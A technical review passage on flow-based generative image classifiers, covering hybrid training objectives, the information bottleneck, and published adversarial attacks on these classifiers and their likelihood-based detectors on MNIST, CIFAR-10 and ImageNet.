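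The split variant borrows Jacobsen and colleagues' division of z into a small part z_s for the class and a large part z_n for everything else. For class k, z_s follows a Gaussian whose mean is 1 in position k and 0 elsewhere. All classes share the covariance σ²I, so the log-odds between classes a and b are

$$\log\frac{p(z_s\mid a)}{p(z_s\mid b)}=\frac{z_a-z_b}{\sigma^2},$$

where z_a and z_b are the entries of z_s for the two classes. These entries therefore act as ordinary logits, and a classification loss can target them directly. The flow does not have to separate the classes in the thousands of other dimensions.

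| Variant | MNIST accuracy | MNIST, bits per dimension | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10, bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 96.9% | 0.95 | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| Reweighted | 99.0% | 1.10 | 83.2% | 3.54 |
| Split | 99.3% | 1.00 | 84.0% | 3.53 |

Reweighting improves accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 26 points but worsens the density by 0.07 bits per dimension. That is about 215 bits per image, whereas knowing the label perfectly would save only 3.3 bits. Maximum likelihood training would therefore not produce this trade-off, so the designer has to impose it through the weights. The split variant has slightly better accuracy and density than the reweighted one on both datasets, but its 84% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is still far below that of good discriminative networks.

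Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues (2024) took reweighting further in *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That*, making the classification term the main loss. Their flow classifier has several Gaussians per class, and they report the best joint results for density and classification so far.

### Label neglect in other density models

Fetaya and colleagues found a similar trade-off in PixelCNN++, which is not a flow. It predicts an image one pixel at a time, using a mixture of ten distributions for each pixel. They assigned one distribution to each class. Trained only on likelihood, the model reached 3.05 bits per dimension, much better than their Glow, but its accuracy was only 25.48%. Adding a heavily weighted classification term raised accuracy to 85.78% but worsened bits per dimension to 3.34.

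However, Li and colleagues mention a conditional PixelCNN++ that classified 72.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the 25% is probably due in part to how Fetaya and colleagues built the class into the model.

A better counterexample comes from a score-based model, which learns to turn noise into images gradually. A deterministic version of this process is a continuous flow, so the model provides a likelihood for every class. In *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021) trained one to maximize the likelihood and reached 95.04% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 3.11 bits per dimension, while a comparable discriminative network reached 95.42%. A model can therefore learn the label even though the label contributes little to the likelihood and the objective only weakly rewards learning it.

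Newer flows still have the problem. *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced TarFlow, a flow made of transformer blocks that process an image patch by patch, and reported the best image likelihoods up to then. *Flowing Backwards* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a class-conditional TarFlow distinguishes ImageNet classes. The test gave the model an equal blend of all class labels, then picked the class whose weight, if increased, would raise the likelihood fastest. Standard flows did poorly, but training the flow's internal features to match those of a pre-trained vision network improved accuracy considerably.

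### Attacks on the label and the density

Fetaya and colleagues attacked the reweighted and split variants. Their detector rejects an image whose score is above 1.4 bits per dimension on MNIST or 4.0 on CIFAR-10. These thresholds accept every unmodified MNIST test digit but only 78.6% of unmodified CIFAR-10 test photographs. If classification errors are equally common among accepted and rejected images, the whole system gives a correct answer for about 66% of the unmodified photographs.

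The attacker could change an MNIST image by an L2 distance of up to 1.5 and a CIFAR-10 image by up to 33/255, or about 0.13. Spread evenly over the image, these limits amount to about 12 grey levels per pixel on MNIST and 0.6 of a grey level per colour-channel value on CIFAR-10.

In the next table, "fooled" is the share of attacks within the budget that changed the label, whether or not the detector flagged them. "Undetected" is the share that changed the label without being flagged.

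| Data and attack | Target of the attack | Reweighted: fooled | Reweighted: undetected | Split: fooled | Split: undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CW | Classifier | 100% | 0% | 100% | 1% |
| MNIST, CW | Classifier and detector | 100% | 17% | 100% | 14% |
| MNIST, boundary | Classifier | 82% | 43% | 80% | 36% |
| MNIST, boundary | Classifier and detector | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, CW | Classifier | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
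| CIFAR-10, CW | Classifier and detector | 99% | 6% | 100% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, boundary | Classifier | 100% | 67% | 100% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, boundary | Classifier and detector | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The classifiers have little or no robustness without the detector. CW changed nearly every predicted label on both datasets, except with the split model on CIFAR-10, where plain CW fooled the classifier in 0% of cases. That result probably reflects a failed run or a misprint rather than real robustness, because the detection-aware CW attack has a harder task and fooled the same classifier every time.

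On CIFAR-10, even the detection-aware CW attack produced undetected adversarial examples in only 3% to 6% of cases, so the detector would have looked excellent if CW had been the only attack used. The detection-aware boundary attack succeeded on every image, which shows that undetected adversarial examples existed within the budget and CW had failed to find them.

Even the plain boundary attack, which ignores the detector, produced undetected examples in 67% and 72% of cases. If the attacked photographs were a representative sample, the detector accepted the adversarial examples almost as often as it accepts unaltered photographs. The low threshold helped the detector, since a threshold with a more usual false-alarm rate would have let even more attacks through.

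Fetaya and colleagues' claim that their MNIST models "defeat strong attacks" holds for the detection-aware boundary attack but not for the plain one, which fooled the reweighted classifier without detection on 43% of the digits and the split classifier on 36%. An attacker could run the plain attack and keep the results that pass the detector. At least these shares of the digits therefore have undetected adversarial examples within the budget, and the true shares may be higher because CW could have succeeded on different digits.

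Unlike the plain boundary attack, the detection-aware version can't pass through images that the detector rejects. On MNIST it never found an adversarial image within the perturbation budget, although the plain attack found misclassified images there that the detector accepts.

### Images between two classes

To find out why the detection-aware boundary attack works on one dataset and not on the other, Fetaya and colleagues blended pairs of images from different classes:

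$$x_\alpha=(1-\alpha)x_0+\alpha x_1,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

The boundary attack moves roughly along the line from an image of the target class to the image under attack. The experiment used only pairs in which the model classified both images correctly and the detector accepted both.

On MNIST, with 1,487 pairs, the blends had much lower likelihood than the original digits. The detector accepted all 100 sampled points along the line for only 0.5% of the pairs. On CIFAR-10, with 1,179 pairs, the blends were on average slightly more likely than the real photographs, and the detector accepted every one. The predicted class also changed smoothly along the line. Fetaya and colleagues conclude that the CIFAR-10 model "mashes" the classes together, so one can move between two Gaussians without crossing a region of low density.

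They repeated the test with MNIST digits on CIFAR-10 backgrounds. The model classified 98% of these images correctly but again assigned high likelihood to the blends, so poor classification can't fully explain the failure on CIFAR-10. They did not attack this model, so it is unknown whether the detection-aware boundary attack would also succeed on it.

Maximum likelihood training does little to stop a model from assigning high likelihood to blended images, because it evaluates the density only on real images. A model that puts half its probability on images that never occur loses only one bit of log-likelihood per real image.

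However, likely blends can also occur when the classes are well separated in latent space. Consider a linear flow with unit Gaussians whose means lie √(2D) apart. A typical image has a squared distance of D from its own mean. Blending it with a typical image of the other class moves it away from that mean but also averages out the random variation of the two images. Up to the midpoint, the squared distance from the nearer mean is

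$$D\,(1-2\alpha+4\alpha^2).$$

This is D at α = 0, falls to 0.75D at α = 0.25, and returns to D at the midpoint. The other half of the line is symmetric. The density therefore never falls below its value at the two ends, even though the means are 78 units apart for D = 3,072. The midpoint would be less likely than the real images only if the means were further apart. Glow is not linear, so this example does not prove that its classes are well separated. However, high likelihoods for blended images do not by themselves prove that Glow fails to separate the classes.

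Another possible explanation, unrelated to the classes, is that the blended images are simple. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) describes an experiment on noise images averaged to different degrees, from pure noise to a single flat colour. Simpler images received higher likelihoods, and complexity accounted for most of the variation. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) argues that a simpler image has a latent vector closer to the origin and a higher log-determinant, which increases both parts of the flow's log-density. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirms the bias towards simpler images in rectified flows, a newer kind of continuous flow.

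Averaging two unrelated photographs reduces contrast and weakens fine detail, which tends to make the picture simpler. Averaging two digits instead produces overlapping grey figures on a black background, and full digits in grey hardly occur in the training data. Image complexity could therefore explain why blends have high likelihood on CIFAR-10 and low likelihood on MNIST. It could also explain the result for digits on photographic backgrounds, since blending them averages the backgrounds too. If complexity is the main cause, reducing the contrast of a single photograph should increase its density similarly. The detector fails under either explanation, but separating the classes better would solve the problem only if class overlap causes it.

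The blends also explain only part of the attack's success. Their high likelihood shows that the detector can miss images that lie between two photographs, but not why the classifier makes mistakes so close to a genuine image. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, two unrelated photographs are about 20 apart in L2 distance, so the midpoint is about 10 from either. The attack ended within 0.13 of the original photograph.

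Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on their score-based classifier with 500 pairs of CIFAR-10 images and found that the likelihood generally dropped between the two images in a pair. Their model thus lacks the defect that Fetaya and colleagues found, and it also classifies better. But PGD still fooled it on all 216 images they tested, both with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and with an L2 budget of 0.5. They tested so few because one forward and backward pass took about 90 minutes.

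Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that likely blends cannot explain why such classifiers lack robustness. Their conclusion is convincing for the label, and it fits the MNIST results above, where CW fooled the classifiers every time even though the blends were unlikely. But they did not use a detector, so their experiment does not show whether the attacked images would have had a suspiciously low density.

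### Wrong labels with normal densities

Li and colleagues had expected the joint density of an image and a false label to reveal an attack. Fetaya and colleagues tested this on unaltered test images by comparing the density under the correct class with that under the most likely wrong class. Even in models that classified well, the density under the wrong class was high enough to look normal.

This follows from the same mismatch in size that makes maximum likelihood neglect the label. Suppose the classifier is 99.999% sure of the correct class. With ten classes, the log-likelihood of the correct class then needs to exceed the others by only

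$$\log 10+\log\frac{0.99999}{0.00001}\approx 13.8\ \text{nats},$$

or 20 bits. The densities of genuine photographs vary far more than this. On CIFAR-10, the threshold of 4.0 bits per dimension is 0.47 above the split model's average and rejects 21.4% of the test images. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 0.6 bits per dimension, or 1,800 bits per image.

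Attaching the wrong label to a photograph therefore lowers its joint density by about 1% of a standard deviation. A drop of a full standard deviation would require the classifier to give the wrong class a probability of about 2⁻¹⁸⁰⁰. The false label is even harder to detect in an adversarial example, because the attacker has changed the image until the false class has the highest density.

### The annulus counterexample

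Imperfect training might explain these failures, but Fetaya and colleagues constructed an example in which even a model close to the true distribution is not safe.

Fetaya and colleagues measure closeness with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a data distribution p and a model q, KL(p‖q) is the average of log p − log q over the data, and maximum likelihood minimizes it. The classes in Gilmer and colleagues' concentric-spheres task do not overlap, so even a small classification error can make one direction of the divergence infinite. Fetaya and colleagues wanted an example in which both KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) are small.

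Such a model can still be vulnerable to undetected adversarial examples, even if it is nearly perfect. These examples have to lie where the model is confidently wrong and also assigns high density. In a nearly perfect model these regions must be small, which is a plausible reason to expect it to be safe. But in high dimensions, a small region can have a very large neighbourhood, and the attacker only needs to start somewhere in that neighbourhood.

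The example has two equally frequent classes in d dimensions. Let U(a, b) be the uniform distribution over all points whose distance from the centre is between a and b. This region is an annulus, or a ball if a = 0. The data follow

$$\begin{aligned}p(x\mid 0)&=\lambda_1U(0,1)+(1-\lambda_1)U(1,1+\Delta),\\ p(x\mid 1)&=\lambda_2U(0,1)+(1-\lambda_2)U(2,3).\end{aligned}$$

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are small and unrelated to the weight in the hybrid objective. Most of class 0 lies in a thin shell just outside the unit ball, and most of class 1 lies far away. A small share of each class lies inside the ball, where class 0 is much more common.

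The model is exactly right about class 1 but wrongly spreads class 0 evenly over the larger ball, with q(x | 0) = U(0, 1 + Δ). The unit ball takes up only 1/(1 + Δ)^d of this volume, so in high dimensions the model places almost none of class 0's probability inside it and misclassifies the points there as class 1.

The proof requires that the correct and the mistaken decisions both have a confidence of at least 1 − δ, and that both KL divergences are at most ε. Setting λ₂ = λ₁δ/(1 − δ) makes class 0 the correct answer inside the ball with probability 1 − δ. For small δ and ε, the other conditions reduce to finding a λ₁ that satisfies

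$$\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\right)^2\frac{1}{(1+\Delta)^d}<\lambda_1<\frac{\varepsilon}{d\log(1+\Delta)}.$$

The lower limit on λ₁ ensures that the model is confidently wrong inside the ball. The upper limit keeps data there rare enough that the mistake has little effect on the KL divergence. As d grows, the lower limit falls exponentially while the upper limit falls only in proportion to 1/d, so a suitable λ₁ exists once d is large enough.

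Take Δ = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1. For d = 148, the lower limit is 0.00733 and the upper limit 0.00709, so no λ₁ works. For d = 149, the limits are 0.00666 and 0.00704, and λ₁ = 0.007 lies between them. With this choice, the three regions have the following properties:

| Distance from the centre | Share of the data | True probability of class 0 | Model's probability of class 0 | Model's density relative to the shell |
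|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 (ball) | 0.35% | 0.99 | 0.0095 | 105 |
| 1 to 1.1 (shell) | 49.65% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 3 (outer annulus) | 50.00% | 0 | 0 | about 10⁻⁶⁵ |

The model classifies 99.65% of the data correctly. Its KL divergence is about 0.03 nats in one direction and 0.004 in the other. The larger value is 0.0003 bits per dimension, far too small to notice in a published score.

An attacker can make the model misclassify almost half of the data. A point in the shell is at most 0.1 away from the unit ball, so a small step towards the centre moves it inside. The correct label is still class 0, with a probability of 99%, but the model now gives class 1 a probability of 99%. The density rises by a factor of 105, so a detector that rejects low-density points does not catch it.

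A two-sided detector could stop this particular attack. The ball has the highest density of the three regions but contains only 0.35% of the data, so the detector could reject everything in it while losing little real data. But the detector fails if we change the example slightly, replacing the outer annulus with a ball of radius 1.066 centred far enough away not to overlap with class 0. Half of the data then have the same density under the model as the adversarial examples, so no density threshold can separate them. The rest of the proof still works because the model still models class 1 exactly.

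The required number of dimensions grows as the attacker's step shrinks. With the same δ and ε, a step of 0.01 requires 1,422 dimensions. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a step of 0.0046 is enough. These step lengths are relative to the radius of the inner ball, so they aren't directly comparable to the pixel budgets in the experiments.

Fetaya and colleagues conclude that it is "impossible to guarantee detectability" even for near-optimal generative classifiers. Their proof only rules out guarantees that rely solely on a small KL divergence. A guarantee might still be possible under stronger assumptions, such as a limit on the model's error everywhere near the data or a constraint on the shape of the classes.

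The proof also does not show that undetectable adversarial examples are inevitable for photographs. Fetaya and colleagues designed both the data and the model's mistake by hand, and nothing indicates that natural images form a rare core inside a thin shell or that a trained flow would make this particular error. Earlier proofs found adversarial examples to be inevitable under certain assumptions about the data, but *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions Using Conditional Generative Models* notes that it "remains unclear" whether those results apply to natural images. The evidence for the failure on CIFAR-10 therefore comes from the attacks themselves, and Fetaya and colleagues leave open whether such weaknesses come from the model or from the geometry of the data.

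## A flow classifier on ImageNet trained with the information bottleneck

Fetaya and colleagues got their class-conditional Glow to 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10 by reweighting the training loss. Ardizzone and colleagues derived a very similar loss from information theory and presented the resulting model, the IB-INN (information bottleneck invertible neural network), at NeurIPS 2020. The same four researchers then built a version for ImageNet and tested it with adversarial attacks.

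### Why an invertible network has no bottleneck

The information bottleneck is a training principle for a network that turns an image X into features Z and predicts the label Y from them. The network minimizes

$$I(X;Z)-\beta\,I(Y;Z),$$

where I is mutual information. The first part penalizes features that retain information about the image, and the second rewards information about the label. A larger β gives the label more weight. Ideally, the features keep only what matters for the class, which leaves an attacker fewer irrelevant details to exploit.

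Some evidence for this came from ordinary discriminative networks. In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016), Alemi, Fischer and colleagues ran a targeted L2 attack on 30 ImageNet images. Fooling their bottleneck network required much larger changes to the images than fooling the unmodified network, and in 13 cases the attack failed to make the bottleneck network predict the target class.

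The information bottleneck principle fails for an invertible network. If Z = f(X) and f has an inverse, Z determines the continuous input X exactly, so I(X;Z) is infinite for every f. Z also contains the same information as X about the label Y, so I(Y;Z) equals I(Y;X) and training can't change it.

### How noise leads to two loss terms

Ardizzone and colleagues avoid this problem by adding Gaussian noise ε with a small standard deviation σ to the image. Flows need some noise on the pixel values anyway. The latent vector z = f(x + ε) then no longer determines x exactly, so the mutual information becomes finite.

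They estimate it with a quantity they call mutual cross-information, which averages over the real data but takes its densities from the model. For the image and the noisy latent vector, it is

$$CI(X;Z)=\mathbb E\big[-\log p(z)\big]+\mathbb E\big[\log p(z\mid x)\big].$$

In the second expectation the image is fixed and only the noise varies. Small noise passes through f almost linearly, so z approximately follows a Gaussian around f(x) with covariance σ²JJᵀ, where J is the Jacobian of f. The average log-density of that Gaussian is

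$$-\log|\det J|-D\log\sigma-\tfrac{D}{2}\log(2\pi e).$$

Only the first of these three terms depends on the network. Dropping the other two leaves

$$\mathcal L_X=-\log p_Z\big(f(x+\varepsilon)\big)-\log|\det J|=-\log p(x+\varepsilon),$$

which is the ordinary negative log-likelihood of a flow. The discarded −D log σ grows without limit as σ approaches zero, and this is how the infinite information of the noise-free case shows up in the formula.

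For the label, the cross-information is the entropy of Y, a constant, plus the average of log p(y | x + ε). Maximizing it therefore means minimizing the usual classification loss. The complete loss for one image is

$$\mathcal L=-\log p(x+\varepsilon)-\beta\log p(y\mid x+\varepsilon).$$

Dividing this objective by β gives the hybrid objective of Nalisnick and colleagues with λ = 1/β. The main difference is that the latent distribution here is a mixture of unit Gaussians with one learned centre per class.

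The derivation doesn't give the flow a bottleneck in the sense that motivated the principle. Anyone who holds z can invert f and recover x + ε, so the true mutual information between X and Z depends only on the noise. Ardizzone and colleagues use this fact in their own proof that the cross-information is an upper bound. The cross-information exceeds the true value by the gap between the best possible average log-likelihood and the model's. Training shrinks this gap without removing any information about the image.

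The added noise (σ = 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level) removes very little information. Rounding to the nearest grey level would recover about 95% of the original pixel values. The paper acknowledges that its model retains orders of magnitude more information than a discriminative bottleneck network, because an accurate density requires it. The details that an attacker could exploit are therefore still in z, so the expected robustness benefit doesn't carry over.

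To check that the noise does no harm, they trained 25 models with σ between 0.0001 and 1. When σ was below about a quarter of a grey level, its value did not affect the losses or the performance. They also prove that the noise changes the estimated probability of any image by at most exp(−Δ²/2σ²), where Δ is one grey level. For their σ this bound is about 0.0005, which is far larger than the probability of a CIFAR-10 image (around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰), so the experiment is better evidence that the noise is harmless.

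### Why class centres separate or collapse

The effect of β becomes visible in how one training step moves the class centres. For an image with label y and latent vector z, gradient descent on the loss moves the centre μ_k in the direction

$$\begin{aligned}&(1-\beta)\,p(k\mid x)\,(z-\mu_k)&&\text{for a wrong class }k,\\&\big[\beta+(1-\beta)\,p(y\mid x)\big]\,(z-\mu_y)&&\text{for the correct class }y.\end{aligned}$$

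The correct centre always moves towards the image. When β is above 1, the wrong centres move away from the image, and those to which the model assigns the highest probability get the strongest push. When β = 1, the wrong centres do not move. The loss is then −log p(x | y) up to a constant, which is the plain class-conditional likelihood loss that researchers had used to train earlier flow classifiers.

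In the one-dimensional model with latent means −1 and +1, the classifier gives an image of the second class at 0.6 a probability of 0.23 of belonging to the wrong class. With β = 1, the correct centre moves towards the image by 0.4 times the learning rate, and the wrong one does not move. With β = 10, the correct centre moves towards the image by 1.2 times the learning rate, and the wrong one moves away by 3.3 times. With β = 0, the label has no effect, and both centres move towards the image.

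Ardizzone and colleagues explain that plain training fails because it lacks repulsion between classes. Nothing penalizes overlapping Gaussians, so their centres tend to collapse together and the flow effectively models only p(x). Repulsion can also be too strong. Completely certain labels imply infinitely separated classes, so the centres keep drifting apart and training becomes unstable. Label smoothing, which treats 5% of each label as uncertain, prevents this.

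In practice they divide the likelihood term by D and use the weight γ = β/D, so γ = 1 means β = 3,072 for CIFAR-10. All the models below use the same invertible network except the ResNet, which has residual blocks instead of coupling blocks. The last column shows how well the likelihood detector separates ordinary test images from copies with a little random noise added.

| Model on CIFAR-10 | Error | Bits per dimension | ROC-AUC, noisy copies |
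|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood term only | not applicable | 4.80 | 91.1% |
| Plain class-conditional likelihood | 61.75% | 4.81 | 91.0% |
| The same with fixed centres | 40.04% | 4.83 | 91.0% |
| IB-INN, γ = 1 | 10.27% | 5.25 | 77.2% |
| IB-INN, classification term only | 8.72% | 17.27 | 50.2% |
| ResNet | 6.51% | not applicable | not applicable |

The third row shows that collapse is only part of the explanation. Ardizzone and colleagues fixed the centres on a hypersphere so they could not merge, and the error was still 40%. A flow must also learn to map each image to the correct centre, and plain likelihood training barely rewards that. On CIFAR-100, with its 100 classes, plain training gave an error of 97.92%, close to random guessing, and fixed centres gave 69.28%. An IB-INN with γ = 0.1 reached 42.57%, compared with 29.27% for the ResNet.

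The balanced IB-INN also classifies better than Fetaya and colleagues' reweighted Glow, which used nearly the same weight and had an error of 16.8%. But Glow had a better likelihood, at 3.54 bits per dimension. The IB-INN, whose architecture follows the ResNet, reached only 4.80 even without a classification term, so the choice of network probably accounts for much of the difference in both error and likelihood.

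Ardizzone and colleagues ran no attacks and say they did not examine adversarial robustness. The noisy copies are the closest thing to an attack in their experiments, and detection of them worsens as the classification term gains weight. When they generated images from the frog class, they got only textures, which suggests that the model recognizes frogs by texture alone and ignores other features.

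### Turning ResNet-50 into a flow

Mackowiak and colleagues modelled their ImageNet network on ResNet-50. They replaced its residual blocks with affine coupling blocks and kept the number of blocks at each resolution. Their network uses reversible transforms where ResNet-50 discards information by pooling. At the end, for example, a discrete cosine transform turns each of 3,072 feature maps into its average and 48 other numbers that describe how the map varies across the image. The resulting latent vector has 150,528 dimensions, as many as the input.

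With 1,000 classes, freely learned class centres would need about 150 million parameters. Mackowiak and colleagues learn only the coordinates for the averages freely and build the rest from 128 shared prototype vectors, which reduces the total to about 22 million. The averages matter most for the label, but removing the other coordinates from the centres lowered accuracy by several points. The whole classifier has 77.5 million parameters and uses 9.1 billion operations per image, compared with 25.6 million and 4.1 billion for ResNet-50.

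They trained versions with different values of β. Here β weights the classification term against the average log-likelihood per dimension, so it corresponds to γ on CIFAR-10.

| β | Accuracy on ImageNet | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (likelihood only) | not applicable | 2.59 |
| 1 | 67.30% | 4.34 |
| 2 | 71.73% | 6.14 |
| 4 | 73.69% | 8.72 |
| 8 | 74.59% | 12.35 |
| 16 | 75.54% | 17.43 |
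| 32 | 76.18% | 22.68 |
| ∞ (classification only) | 76.27% | 47.01 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.40% | not applicable |

At its most accurate, the flow comes within 1.1 points of ResNet-50, far closer than earlier generative classifiers had come on much easier data. However, its density estimates worsen quickly as β increases, and from β = 4 upwards they are worse than the 8 bits per dimension of a model that assigns every image the same probability. The flow's density can still differ between normal and unusual images, but it is no longer a useful estimate of how probable an image is.

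The learned centres lie close together, especially those of similar classes. The overlap between the Gaussians for "tabby" and "tiger cat" alone makes the model 20% uncertain between the two classes on average. The published distance map has a scale of 1.5 to 4.0, whereas random centres like FlowGMM's would be about 549 apart in the same number of dimensions.

Moving from one class centre to the midpoint between it and another centre 4 units away lowers the latent log-density by 2 nats, whereas the latent log-density of samples from a single class has a standard deviation of about 274 nats. A change of class is therefore practically undetectable from the latent density, and a detector has to rely on other traces the attack leaves in the image.

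Fine noise is one such trace. Mackowiak and colleagues measured how far away a pixel can be and still noticeably affect a given position in the final feature maps. For β up to 4, the region was only about 64 pixels wide, the width that downsampling alone produces. They suggest that local details matter more for the likelihood than features that span the image.

### Common corruptions

Before the attacks, Mackowiak and colleagues tested the models on a standard set of 15 image corruptions, such as noise, blur, snow and reduced contrast, each at five levels of severity. Researchers had long assumed that generative classifiers are more robust to such corruptions. In the table, the mean corruption error is a normalized error rate (lower is better). The other columns give the ROC-AUC of the detector, a variant of the typicality test that cuts off equal shares of the training images at both ends.

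| Model | Mean corruption error | Gaussian noise | Reduced contrast | Snow | Average of 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 98.5 | 95.3% | 97.0% | 33.0% | 75.6% |
| β = 2 | 92.5 | 94.8% | 95.2% | 30.9% | 73.6% |
| β = 8 | 86.8 | 89.3% | 71.2% | 37.6% | 65.9% |
| β = ∞ | 83.4 | 39.5% | 48.5% | 40.9% | 44.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 78.2 | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable |

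The flow classifiers handled corrupted images worse than ResNet-50 at every β. Part of the gap comes from their lower accuracy on clean images, but they also did worse on a second score that measures only the errors added by corruption (113 to 119, compared with 109). Their uncertainty rose somewhat more on corrupted images than ResNet-50's did.

At low β, the model easily detects noise and reduced contrast but fails on some other corruptions. For example, it scores images with added snow as more typical than genuine photographs. Mackowiak and colleagues consider β = 2 the most robust choice overall because it detects many corruptions and still classifies reasonably well. They report an average of 67.9% for β = 1, but the 15 individual values average 75.6%, so β = 1 was probably slightly better at detection than β = 2.

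### Attacks on the classifier

Mackowiak and colleagues say they only want to know whether generative classifiers are naturally more robust on ImageNet, and are not proposing a defence. They chose 200 test images at random, gave each a random target class, and ran the CW attack with full access to the model. They fixed c, the weight on fooling the classifier, at 10 and stopped the search when the objective had not improved for 20 consecutive steps.

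They varied two attack settings. The first was κ, the margin by which the target class must lead, which they set to 0.01, 1 or ∞. At κ = 0.01 a lead of 1% in probability is enough, while at κ = ∞ the attack keeps increasing the lead. The second was d, the weight on the penalty for a log-density that differs from the training median, which they set to 0, 66 or 1,000. At d = 0 the attacker ignores the detector.

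The attacks succeeded on 98% to 100% of the images for every trained classifier and every setting. Robustness in this experiment therefore only means how much the attack had to change the image and whether the detector noticed. Mackowiak and colleagues report these results for κ = 0.01, with the size of the change given as the average distance between a pixel's original and altered colour, on a scale from 0 to 1:

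| Model | Change, d = 0 | Change, d = 1,000 | ROC-AUC, d = 0 | ROC-AUC, d = 66 | ROC-AUC, d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.016 | 0.031 | 91.7% | 85.5% | 75.3% |
| β = 2 | 0.014 | 0.019 | 77.3% | 61.7% | 36.8% |
| β = 4 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 49.9% | 45.6% | 35.6% |
| β = 8 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 65.0% | 61.6% | 37.6% |
| β = 16 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 72.7% | 70.2% | 50.4% |
| β = 32 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 77.6% | 77.0% | 64.9% |
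| β = ∞ | 0.007 | 0.009 | 56.3% | 56.4% | 53.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.008 | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable |

Mackowiak and colleagues conclude that an attack must change an image about twice as much to fool the generative classifier as to fool ResNet-50. This holds at β = 1, where the attack changed pixels by about four grey levels, compared with two for ResNet-50. The advantage shrinks as β grows and is gone by β = 16. Getting the twofold margin means giving up ten points of accuracy, and a change of four grey levels is still hard to see.

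With κ = 1, the results were almost the same, although the change for ResNet-50 is given as 0.08, probably a misprint for 0.008. With κ = ∞, the changes were much larger, and those for β = 1 (0.180) and ResNet-50 (0.056) were clearly visible. The detector then caught nearly all attacked images, even at d = 1,000, for every β except 16, where the ROC-AUC fell to 60%.

Detection is near-perfect at κ = ∞ because the classifier is most confident far outside the data, as at x = 3 in the one-dimensional example. But an attacker does not need to go that far, since a small lead for the wrong class is enough to change the label.

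### Hiding from the detector

At κ = 0.01 and β = 1, the detector has a ROC-AUC of 91.7% when the attacker ignores it, meaning that an attacked image looks less typical than a genuine one in about 92% of random pairs. If the scores of both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, a detector that rejects 5% of genuine images would catch only about 62% of attacked ones. At a ROC-AUC of 75.3%, the value for d = 1,000, it would catch about 25%.

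At β = 1, the detection-aware attack had to change the image about twice as much as the attack that ignored the detector to achieve this (0.031 instead of 0.016). Detection was still falling between d = 66 and d = 1,000, so 75% may not be the lowest value an attacker could reach.

At β = 2, the value of 36.8% is well below chance. An attack that moved every image exactly to the median would reduce the score to 0%, because the detector treats the median as perfectly typical. A defender could reject images that are too close to the median, but the attacker could then aim for a randomly chosen typical value. An informed attacker can thus use a change of about five grey levels to defeat the detector of the model that Mackowiak and colleagues judged best overall at handling corruptions.

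At d = 1,000, the detector did much better at β = 32 than at β = 2, even though the β = 32 model is useless as a density estimate. Detection therefore does not decline steadily as β rises. Mackowiak and colleagues don't explain this result, but the same d may affect some models more than others because their log-densities vary by different amounts.

The detection-aware attack uniformly lowers the contrast of the images. The noise that changes the label lowers an image's likelihood under the model, while reduced contrast raises it, so combining the two brings the likelihood back to a typical value. The corruption tests show that the detector easily recognizes strong noise or strongly reduced contrast alone, because each moves the likelihood outside its typical range. The detector uses only this one number, so it misses the two abnormal features when their effects cancel out.

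In the earlier example, two neighbouring pixels each have a standard deviation of 0.25, and their correlation is 0.98. If their shared brightness and their difference each lie one standard deviation from the mean, noise that brightens one pixel and darkens the other by 0.01 lowers the log-density by 0.08 on average. Reducing the contrast by about 4% restores the log-density. This moves a typical pixel by about 0.01, as much as the noise did, and weakens the noise by only 4%. The attacker can reduce the contrast gradually, which makes it practical to stop between the detector's two thresholds.

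### Certainty about the wrong class

When fooled, the flows with β = 1 and β = 2 were almost 100% confident in the wrong class, even at κ = 0.01, while ResNet-50's average confidence was 67%. On the original images, the flow with β = 1 had been much less certain than ResNet-50, with an average output entropy of 1.92 compared with 1.02. The attack reduced the flow's entropy to practically zero but raised ResNet-50's to 1.84.

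On unaltered images, the flow with β = 1 is better calibrated than ResNet-50, which is one of the advantages of generative classifiers. When it is more than 99.7% confident, it errs 3.9 times as often as a perfectly calibrated model would, compared with 6.8 times for ResNet-50. Adversarial attacks reverse this advantage, and the flow's confidence then gives no warning of errors. Mackowiak and colleagues conclude that generative classifiers seem more vulnerable in this respect.

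They observed that the extreme confidence arises late in the attack, when the classifier is already wrong and the attack is only minimizing the change to the image. They attribute this to z moving into an even more confident region as the image moves back towards the original.

The high confidence also means the attack stopped too early. If the target class leads by more than κ, the attacker can move the image slightly closer to the original and still keep the required lead, so the current change isn't the smallest that works. At the smallest change, the lead would be exactly κ, which for κ = 0.01 limits the confidence to 50.2%. ResNet-50's 67% also exceeds this limit, but by much less than the flow's 100%.

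The reported changes are therefore upper limits, and a more thorough attack might narrow the twofold gap between the flow and ResNet-50, though it is hard to say by how much. If the flow's log-odds are very steep, even a tiny excess in the pixels could produce near-certainty.

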